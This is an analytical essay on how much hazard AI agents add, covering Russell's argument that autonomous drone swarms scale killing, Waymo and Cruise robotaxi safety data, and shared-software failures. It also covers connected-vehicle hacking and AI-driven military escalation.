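Weapons that kill one person at a time can kill a great many people if enough of them are used. Rifles have done so in many wars, but someone had to carry each rifle. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons remove this requirement, so a few people could use small weapons to kill on the scale of a chemical or nuclear attack. His argument challenges the claim that the platform determines the worst possible harm, without assuming that any single platform becomes more dangerous.

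### Russell's argument from scale

Computer scientists call a system scalable if buying a thousand times as much hardware lets it do a thousand times as much. A search engine can answer billions of queries a day because its owner can add computers without adding staff in proportion. Russell (2016) applied the idea to killing in *Robots in war*, arguing that a million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers, who in turn need almost a whole state to support them, while a million autonomous weapons would need "just a few people" to acquire and program them.

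This leads to mass killing only if five premises are true:

- Control: no weapon needs its own operator.
- Price: each weapon is cheap enough to buy in very large numbers.
- Recognition: the software finds its targets often enough.
- Delivery: somebody can bring the weapons within range in bulk.
- Defence: the victims can't stop most of them.

Software can control the weapons and recognise targets, but price, delivery and defence depend mostly on hardware and on how the victims have prepared. A critic can therefore accept everything Russell believes about AI and still reject his conclusion.

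Russell's worry is also limited to small weapons. An autonomous tank still costs millions of dollars, and he told Breaking Defense that there are far cheaper ways to destroy a city. His fullest version of the argument is *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2022. He argued there that a lethal machine with no person on board or at the controls could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and speculated that a shipping container could hold a million of them.

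The container figure is hard to believe for any drone now in use. A large container holds about 67 cubic metres, so a million drones would have 67 cubic centimetres each, about a fifth of a drinks can. The Turkish Kargu-2, Russell's example of an autonomous weapon already on sale, is the size of a dinner plate. A smaller drone also has a smaller battery and a shorter range, so the cheapest weapons are the hardest to get within range of a target.

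The premise that the weapons can recognize their targets is easier to satisfy. Russell told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such a weapon would need to be only 90 percent reliable, and that even 50 percent would be fine. An attacker who wants to kill civilians doesn't need the much better software that an army would need to spare them. Evidence that AI still confuses civilians with soldiers therefore does little to refute Russell.

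However, he also warns that a swarm could kill every member of one ethnic group in a city, or every male aged between 12 and 60. Selecting victims like this would require much better recognition than killing at random. Killing at random often needs no agent, because older automation can fly a drone to fixed coordinates without a pilot. An agent adds the ability to find particular people or moving targets.

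### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

Russell had trouble explaining this to officials. One senior Pentagon official assured him that autonomous weapons wouldn't take over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer in the *Terminator* films, but Russell had never been worried about that. So he wrote a one-page outline for a short film, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, paid for the film.

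The film "Slaughterbots" premiered at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in November 2017. In it, an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers use such drones to kill politicians and students. The drone was computer-generated, but many of Russell's colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. He told Crowder that a wartime crash programme could build a working version in less than two years.

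Paul Scharre, who had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, replied to the film within weeks. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called it effective propaganda and "very much science fiction". Mind Matters (2018) quotes four assumptions that he thought ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful": that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

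Scharre's doubt about mass production has held up least well. According to the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), Russell and his co-authors replied in January 2018 that the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, was already in mass production. The Hudson Institute has since cited an estimate of 10,000 drones used per day in the war in Ukraine, and The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that small quadcopters now cause most of the battlefield casualties there. But Scharre also doubted that governments would build these drones as weapons of mass destruction, and no government has yet sent tens of thousands at once to wipe out a population.

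The war has also weakened his claim about terrorists' access, because governments can't keep drones from terrorists by guarding military depots if shops sell them. In a 2026 exercise in Sweden, Ukrainian soldiers playing the enemy tracked down a Leopard 2 tank with a Chinese-made drone bought online, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game*.

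The evidence on defences is mixed. In 2017 Russell knew of no effective countermeasure. He mentioned a Navy laser that could shoot down one drone at a time, and he thought engineers could protect drones against electromagnetic pulses. Crowder asked whether defenders could send up their own drones. Russell agreed, but said they would need to have them in place almost everywhere an attack might happen.

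Ukraine now uses interceptor drones against attack drones. According to Just Security, Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day by early 2026, and in February interceptors brought down 70 percent of the Shaheds destroyed around Kyiv. Shaheds are large attack drones of Iranian design, far easier to spot than a drone the size of a shoe-polish tin. The 70 percent is a share of the Shaheds destroyed, so it doesn't show how many got through.

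Attackers have done well elsewhere. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukrainian strikes a hundred kilometres or more behind the front have forced Russia to rebuild its air defences. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress in May 2026 that nobody in the world had good solutions to swarms attacking a helicopter, according to Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026). Scharre was right that defences would be developed, but protecting a whole country with them is expensive, and a city at peace would have few of them.

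His doubt about large terrorist attacks has held up best. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones and terrorism, gives some reasons for it in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). Terrorists tend to adopt new technology slowly, and even a rich group can struggle with it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had perhaps a billion dollars but apparently failed to make botulinum toxin, which can kill in minute amounts. One member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was the toxin and climbed out unharmed.

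Russell replied that the cult had to make its own biological weapons because nobody sells them, whereas companies already advertise autonomous drones. He expects these drones to spread as rifles did, with some 75 million Kalashnikovs now in private hands. That is a good answer about small drones, but a group hiding from the police would still struggle to store, move and launch the thousands needed for a large attack.

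Scharre's view of the technology has moved closer to Russell's. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he predicted that armies would probably fight with swarms of thousands of cooperating drones within several decades. He still considered a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, but he thought governments might agree to ban those that target people. Russell has also considered a narrower ban, on small antipersonnel weapons.

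### What would make a swarm a weapon of mass destruction?

Whether a drone swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction depends partly on the definition, and one scholar found 20 in use by the US government alone. Some cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which excludes drones however many people they kill. Others include any weapon that can kill on a similar scale.

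Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, applied the term "weapon of mass destruction" only to armed swarms that move and choose targets without human control. His reasons were that such a swarm could kill very large numbers of people and that its software couldn't reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers. The second reason conflicts with Russell's fear of selective killing. Both dangers could be real, though, because crude software would kill whoever was there, while very good software could hunt down a chosen group.

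Kallenborn told the Future of Life Institute that a million drones could perhaps do as much harm as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, though far less than the largest hydrogen bombs. The arithmetic is plausible, since the Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 100,000 people and a million drones would match that if one in ten killed someone. But defenders could limit the harm by shooting down many of the drones, whereas a nuclear bomb releases its energy in an instant. Kallenborn expects swarms to be poor deterrents because a rival that trusts its defences might not fear them.

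Russell warns that a drone war would have no threshold as clear as the first nuclear explosion. Deaths could rise from ten to a thousand and then a hundred thousand without any single moment when other governments felt obliged to step in.

Kallenborn is most worried about mistakes. Drones in a swarm share information and adjust to one another. If one mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and passes this on to 10,000 others, they may all act on it. Russia's V2U drones show how this could happen on a small scale. According to The Straits Times, the colour painted on a drone's wings sets its place in a queue of targets. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead can jump the queue and take its followers with it. This hazard comes entirely from the way the drones coordinate, since each carries the same explosive as before.

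Sharing information also makes a swarm vulnerable. Kallenborn notes that defenders can jam the signals between its members or exploit flaws in the rules that coordinate them. An attacker can avoid these weaknesses by using drones that each find targets independently, but those drones may all dive at the same target.

### How many drones one person controls

Russell's argument depends most on the premise that autonomous weapons don't each need an operator. He accepts that this makes no difference to small attacks. He told Crowder that somebody with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who would be more effective for now. Software becomes necessary only for tens of thousands of drones.

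In ordinary use, even a small drone needs a crew of several people. The Ukrainians at the Swedish exercise had six people in the field at a time, in one reconnaissance team and one strike team.

Several companies are trying to reverse this ratio. The Ukrainian firm Swarmer reportedly had its first combat success in September 2025, when one operator controlled a scout drone and two bomber drones. The operator found a target with the scout, and the bombers attacked it automatically. Swarmer says it has since tested swarms of up to 25 drones. Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, lets drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until an operator assigns them targets. A Ukrainian soldier says it stopped massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for drones flown one by one.

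Manufacturers report higher numbers from exercises. In a June 2026 press release about a US Navy exercise in Florida, Swarm Aero (2026) claimed that its software let one operator command both aircraft and boats through a whole mission, from finding a target to checking the damage. Its chief executive spoke of "dozens" of machines, but the company listed seven platforms and three shots, all of which hit, in its results. A system that missed half its shots would still hit three out of three about one time in eight. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes a French system that is also meant to let one operator control several aircraft. The Pentagon's 2026 prize competition for swarming suggests that it also wants each person to control more drones.

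Larger figures usually don't show how many drones one person could control in combat. In 2017 the Pentagon publicised a test in which 103 unarmed microdrones flew together and made collective decisions, but they didn't have to find or attack anything. Corporate events routinely include displays of more than 3,000 quadcopters, but no enemy jams them and every drone has a planned route. At Project Flytrap, a US Army exercise in Lithuania in May 2026, soldiers sometimes massed tens of drones at once, but nearly 1,000 people took part, and the Army didn't say how many drones each soldier controlled.

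The best figure from combat is therefore three drones per operator, while Russell's argument depends on thousands. Scharre said in late 2025 that most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled and didn't cooperate with each other. *Ukraine's drone war ignites European production drive* (McElroy, 2026) describes a soldier with eight AI-enabled drones in a backpack, but as a vision of the future. Lorenz Meier, whose company Auterion makes software for such drones, thinks militaries could be using them widely by late 2027.

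Today's low ratios of drones to operators don't refute Russell, because they partly reflect how much control armies want to keep. Kallenborn points out that a security guard can watch 50 screens of empty corridors, but nobody can follow 50 drones in a battle where the enemy is moving and hiding. An army that wants a person to approve each attack will always need many people. In Reason's *AI Warfare Is Boring but Deadly*, Kallenborn says commanders want to manage violence carefully because it serves political goals. Someone who wants only to kill as many people as possible has no reason to supervise each drone, and one person can launch many more drones than they can supervise.

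### When operators are the limit

A simple model shows how much this matters. The number of weapons that a force can use at once depends on whichever resource runs out first:

weapons in use = the smallest of (operators × weapons per operator), (weapons in stock) and (weapons that can be brought within range)

Suppose a force has 1,000 trained operators and enough transport for everything it owns. The table shows how many drones it can use at once with three different stockpiles. All the figures are invented.

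| Drones per operator | Stock of 1,000,000 | Stock of 5,000 | Stock of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

If 1,000 operators have a million drones, the number of operators limits the force, which grows in proportion to the number of drones each operator can control. With 5,000 drones, better software increases the force until each operator controls five, and then drone production becomes the limit. With 1,000 drones, the software adds no drones to the force, though it might make each one more accurate. A shortage of transport would have the same effect as a shortage of drones.

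Harm can grow faster than the number of drones if the defence has a fixed capacity. Suppose defenders can stop 800 drones at a time. If 1,000 attack, 200 get through. Tripling the attack to 3,000 lets 2,200 through, which is eleven times as many. But an agent that raised the number from 200 to 600 would get none past the same defenders.

The table counts only the people at the controls. If a drone has a crew of six, including one pilot, replacing the pilot with software leaves five people. The same 600 people could then operate 120 drones instead of 100, a gain of only a fifth. For Russell's million weapons to need "no support personnel", software or factories would have to replace the other five people as well.

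Ground crews, though, can prepare drones over several weeks and store them, whereas pilots must be available while the drones are flying. A force that relies on pilots can use only as many drones at once as it has pilots, however large its stock. With autonomous drones, it could use the whole stock at once. Autonomy might therefore greatly increase the number of drones an army can use in an hour while adding little to the number it uses in a year.

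At 10,000 drones a day, the two sides in the Ukraine war use a million in about 100 days, most of them flown by human pilots. Small weapons can therefore do enormous harm in total without AI agents. But that harm takes two armies to inflict, and it is spread along a front and over months. Russell fears that a few people could do as much harm in one place and all at once.

Different forces face different limits. Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators* reports that the Army is turning to training because it has more small attack drones than people who can fly them. Letting each operator fly more drones would immediately add to its force, but easier controls might too, since Ukrainian soldiers learn to use guidance modules in a day or less. According to the Hudson Institute, Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its commanders see drones as a way to add force without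 matching Russia's numbers.

A terrorist cell with twenty drones and twenty members already has a pilot for each drone, and the hard part is getting explosives and avoiding the police. An agent would add little to the size of the attack unless the agent made the drones more accurate or immune to jamming. It could add more if someone sold the group thousands of ready-to-use drones, which is why Russell wants to keep large quantities off the market, as governments have done with chemical weapons.

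The added hazard therefore depends on the owner's resources as well as on the machine and its program. If a shortage of operators limits how many drones the owner can use, an agent adds hazard even though each drone carries no more explosive than before. The severity claim is then true of each drone but not of the force as a whole. If production or delivery is the limit, the same agent on the same drone adds little. An inspector would have to count the drones, trucks and pilots to tell which case applies, because examining one drone and its software wouldn't show it.

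## Does an AI driver make civilian vehicles more dangerous?

Civilian cars are a good place to measure the hazard an AI agent adds, because nearly all the harm they cause is accidental, human drivers provide a baseline, and American companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes to the government. The best data come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's software counts as an AI agent because it decides when to brake, turn and change lanes on the way to a destination.

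So far, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. But they all run much the same software, so one fault can affect the whole fleet.

### Waymo's crash record

The strongest independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The cars drove about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, while people drove about 222 billion (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

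Deciding which crashes to count was hard. Robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, but people usually call the police only about something worse. So the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had opened, but usually not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. They counted only 22 percent of the 736 crashes they considered from all companies.

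Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of those crashes. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Because there were only 64 crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for that reduction is roughly 59 to 75 percent. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven few miles there.

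Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human-driven cars did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. The second figure suggests that abrupt braking isn't a major problem, although people often complain that robotaxis brake abruptly and cause other cars to run into them.

Waymo's own researchers have published similar findings in a peer-reviewed journal. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Waymo has since used the same methods for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

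| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle behind another | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
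| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |

Allowing for chance in these counts, the 95 percent interval is about 79 to 85 percent for all injury crashes and 85 to 99 percent for serious ones. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, usually with the robotaxi in front, so better robotaxi software can prevent only some of them.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo's benchmark uses crashes that police recorded in the counties where the company operates. It excludes freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, and raises the number of injury crashes to account for the roughly 32 percent that people don't report.

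Without the last adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate, so the conclusion changes little. In a single city, though, the choice of method can matter a great deal. Waymo calculates 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes there. These figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but neither is enough on its own to establish Waymo's safety record in the city.

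A more serious objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers, beginners and old cars. Waymo's robotaxis are fairly new and have modern safety features, so some of the reduction is due to the car, not the AI driver. Waymo concedes that newer human-driven cars have better records than average, and says nobody publishes the data needed for a comparison with human taxi drivers. The average driver is still a reasonable baseline for deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because that is who drives now.

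Empty cars also affect the injury figures. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside, but a robotaxi on its way to a customer has none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that about half of all driverless crashes involved an empty robotaxi. Among crashes severe enough to compare, 28 percent of the driverless ones injured somebody, against 66 percent of the human ones. When the robotaxi had a passenger, the figure was 44 percent. Empty robotaxis therefore explain about 42 percent of the gap in how often a crash injures someone, but they don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes. Because empty cars add miles without carrying anyone, the benefit per passenger trip is also smaller than the benefit per mile.

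Waymo's record is also too short for a reliable comparison of death rates. Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers might have had about three in the distance Waymo has covered. That distance is far too short to rule out a very rare accident that harms many people at once.

These results apply only to Waymo. Other companies report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. A worse AI driver in the same car could easily be more dangerous than a person.

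Even a safer car like Waymo's may not reduce the total number of crashes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. The city probably had fewer crashes overall if Waymo rides replaced trips in human-driven cars, but some of the crashes were additional if the rides replaced bus trips or the cars often drove around empty.

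### One fault in a thousand vehicles

A crash rate doesn't show whether vehicles fail one at a time or all together. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless vehicles, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. On average, one vehicle fails per day:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

If the faults are independent, like worn brakes in separate cars, the chance that exactly k vehicles fail on a given day is:

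P(k) = C(1000, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(1000 − k)

C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k vehicles from 1,000. On about 37 percent of days, no vehicle fails. The chances of ten failures, eleven failures and so on add up to about one in ten million, so a day with ten or more would occur less than once every 20,000 years on average.

Now suppose that the only possible fault is in software that all the vehicles share. Each vehicle still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and the average is still one failure a day. But all 1,000 vehicles fail together, on average one day in 1,000, or about once every three years, and none fail on the other days.

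Real fleets have both kinds of fault, and even a small shared part matters:

| Share of each vehicle's risk that comes from a shared fault | Average failures per day | Chance that ten or more fail on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

If 1 percent of the risk comes from a shared fault, a mass failure becomes about a hundred times more likely, while the average risk stays the same.

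Whether a shared fault makes the city more dangerous depends on what happens after the cars fail. A tow truck can deal with one stopped car a day, but a thousand cars stopped at once could block ambulances and fire engines and so do much more than a thousand times the harm. In that case the shared fault raises expected harm as well as worst-case harm.

Human drivers' crashes aren't fully independent either, since black ice or a public holiday with heavy drinking can cause many on the same night. Most faults need a trigger, so vehicles that all have the same fault don't always fail together. A flooded road triggers a fault only in the cars that reach it, while a power cut or a bad software update can trigger one across a whole city.

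### The Boeing 737 MAX

The deadliest recent example of a shared software fault involved conventional automation, which used rules written by engineers, not a trained model. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like the earlier models, Boeing added a program called MCAS that automatically lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that it was too high.

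The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 10 March 2019, false readings activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

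Boeing added MCAS because of the airframe, and a faulty sensor started each accident, but the software made the sensor fault deadly. On an older 737, the same fault would have caused confusing warnings, but pilots could still have flown the aircraft. Every MAX had the same design, but the two crashes came more than four months apart because each was triggered by a bad sensor on a single aircraft.

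The fleet stopped flying at once when regulators around the world grounded nearly 400 aircraft. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, to act only once each time the nose rose too high, and to leave the pilots enough control to overcome it.

The MCAS case fits part of the component view, because a crash of any airliner that size could kill as many people, so MCAS didn't raise the worst possible harm from one aircraft. But an inspector who knew everything about the wings and engines and nothing about the program would have missed the danger. The case also shows that a shared fault doesn't require AI, so the older automation that an AI agent replaces may already have this hazard.

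### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, had about 950 driverless cars in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of these cars. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

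The software had classified the collision as a side impact. Its rule after a side impact was to move out of traffic, which is usually sensible because a stopped car can cause another crash. As at the chemical plant in Leveson's example, a reasonable rule did harm because the computer's model of the situation was wrong.

A human driver caused the first impact, and the car's weight caused much of the injury. But most people who knew they had just hit a pedestrian wouldn't drive on to find a parking space, so the dragging was an added hazard from the driving software. Cruise recalled all 950 cars in November and changed the software so they would stay stopped after a similar collision. The company estimated that without the change, a comparable collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

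Such a rare event would hardly change an average crash rate, which is one reason to investigate individual accidents as well as study statistics. The fleet's uniformity did not make this accident worse, because only one car encountered the conditions that triggered it. The uniformity mattered afterwards, when California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

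### Waymo's recalls and stoppages

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, then drove into the water. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators estimated all of them had the defect, as one would expect of a fault in shared software.

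Uniformity also helped Waymo respond. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, every affected car had new maps and stricter weather limits on the day of the incident. Nobody could retrain every driver in Texas that quickly. But the changes didn't fully solve the problem. SFist (2026) reported in May that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas.

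Some of Waymo's other fixes seem to have failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In November 2026, federal investigators began to examine whether Waymo's update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after the update. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and we can't tell whether Waymo's cars do it more often without knowing how many buses they waited for correctly.

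The same thing happened on freeways. In May 2026 Waymo stopped its freeway trips because its cars had driven into closed construction zones, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars, by NHTSA's count. It let the cars back onto freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three robotaxis entered a construction zone near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic.

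California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the state's motor vehicle department as calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in other states. It also issued two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for cars that didn't respond properly to police hand signals. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recall documents list eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

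The three cars near Burlingame ran copies of the same software and made the same mistake in the same place, which is a small-scale common-cause failure. These incidents are consistent with Waymo's low crash rate on city streets, but that rate doesn't measure the danger to road workers behind a barrier, who rely on traffic staying in the open lanes.

In all these recalls, the main danger came from the driving software, which was the same in every car. The trigger was local each time, so the cars failed one, two or three at a time. But in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected robotaxis across the city. IBTimes UK reports that they halted in traffic and caused gridlock. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and that the outage produced a surge of these requests. The requests all went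 to the same small group of people, while human drivers could cross without asking anyone.

At least one crash is hard to blame on the software. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) says the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and that Waymo reported minor injuries. A careful human driver might have gone more slowly outside a school, or might have hit the child harder. Federal investigators opened an inquiry into whether the car was cautious enough.

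### Vehicles as weapons

Vehicles can also do great harm when someone intends it, and the baseline without AI is already high. In July 2016 a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people. In January 2025 another man drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans, killing 14. The danger in both attacks came from a heavy vehicle and a driver who wanted to kill, and neither needed an AI agent or a computer network.

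A robotaxi would be a poor choice for such an attack because its software brakes for pedestrians, its cameras record the journey, and the company knows who ordered it and can take it out of service. Replacing the human driver probably lowers the hazard from these attacks, but only a little, because an attacker can use an ordinary truck instead.

The hazard would rise if someone could direct a vehicle without being in it. Vehicle attackers often die or go to prison, which presumably deters some people. A remote attacker would run less risk, but would first have to gain control of the car.

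### Taking over a connected car

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over some of the controls of an ordinary car, a Jeep Cherokee, through the internet while a *Wired* journalist who had agreed to the test was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles and said it knew of no injuries from the flaw.

The Jeep had no AI driver. The danger came from a network connection that reached the car's controls, and more than a million vehicles had the same weakness because they were built alike. Researchers have since found flaws in other makers' cars, but the publicly known ones have more often let an intruder track, unlock or start a car than drive it.

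Connected vehicles have become much more common since 2015. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a Chinese electric bus and concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus remotely. Regulators have started to respond. United Nations rules that apply in Europe and Japan require manufacturers to show that they manage cyber risks before they can sell a new model. The United States has banned certain Chinese and Russian software from connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

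No public report appears to describe an attacker driving a whole fleet of robotaxis. In a much simpler attack in Moscow in September 2022, someone abused Yandex Taxi's booking system to send dozens of taxis to the same street, causing a traffic jam. Those taxis had human drivers, who could see that something was wrong and leave.

An AI driver could increase the harm done by an intruder who takes over cars through their network connections, in two ways. First, nobody may be in the car to notice the problem and brake. Second, one person, or another AI agent, could direct 1,000 cars at once if the cars could drive themselves and accepted the intruder's orders. With ordinary cars, the intruder would have to steer each one, which is the same limit that a shortage of pilots puts on drones.

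Engineers can reduce this danger by giving each car a separate braking system that no remote command can switch off. Updates are harder to protect, because a faulty or malicious one could spread as fast as a useful one. Waymo changed the limits on nearly 3,800 cars within a day of the San Antonio flood. A company can test each update on a few cars first, but then the rest of the fleet waits longer for the fix.

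## Can AI agents make war more likely without any new weapon?

How much harm a weapon does depends partly on how often people use it. If AI agents made a war between nuclear-armed states even slightly more likely, they could add a great deal of expected harm without anyone building a new missile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people and that agents raised its yearly probability by 1 in 100,000. The added hazard would be 1,000 expected deaths a year:

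100,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000

Specialists discuss this danger in terms of strategic stability. *Introduction* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), which opens a journal issue on emerging technologies, defines this as a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. States can also escalate without meaning to. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls escalation accidental when a machine fails, a person makes a mistake or a unit slips out of control, and inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but doesn't know that it has crossed a line its opponent cares about. An agent could contribute to either kind, whether it advises a general or controls drones itself.

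### Less time to decide

Leaders can use only the time that remains after other people and machines have done their work:

time to decide = time until the attack lands − time to detect and confirm it − time to send orders

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If confirming the launch took 10 minutes and sending orders took 5, a president would have 15 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the launch in 5 minutes would leave 20. Agents can therefore lengthen the time leaders have to decide as well as shorten it, and Horowitz and colleagues expected well-designed automation to lengthen it in a crisis.

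The danger comes from the speed of the opponent's forces. Suppose one side's agents find targets, assign drones and attack within minutes. The other side's commanders can't wait for complete information, so they let their own software respond, which puts the first side under the same pressure. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that people in a hurry rely on quick, intuitive judgment instead of careful thought.

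In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast, Horowitz worries less about an autonomous jet on a mission that people assigned than about software that runs a whole campaign. He imagines the commander of US forces in the Pacific letting an algorithm decide which weapons hit which targets. If an accident happened then, people might have little chance to stop the other side's response.

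This argument remains untested at the scale of a whole campaign. The Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado is evidence that haste can kill people, but it doesn't show whether haste can start a war.

### Opposing systems that react to each other

An army can test its own software for years but can't test it against the enemy's, which is secret. Two programs can each follow a sensible rule and still produce a result that neither owner wanted. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs for the same biology textbook. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price just below the first. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 percent:

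1.2706 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268

The price passed $23 million before anyone stepped in.

Something similar could happen between patrol drones. One side's drones might follow any aircraft that comes within ten kilometres, while the other side's software treats being followed as preparation for an attack and calls for reinforcements. More drones then arrive on both sides. A person could break the cycle at any step, but only if it ran slowly enough for someone to notice. A state also couldn't take back a missile the way the booksellers could correct their prices.

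The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from markets and simulations. Real armed forces rarely publish how their software behaves near an opponent's.

### Operators who trust the machine too much

Automation bias means trusting a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz gives the example of software that is right 80 percent of the time but that users treat as right 95 percent of the time. They stop looking for errors, as did some airline pilots who believed the autopilot despite other signs of trouble and then crashed.

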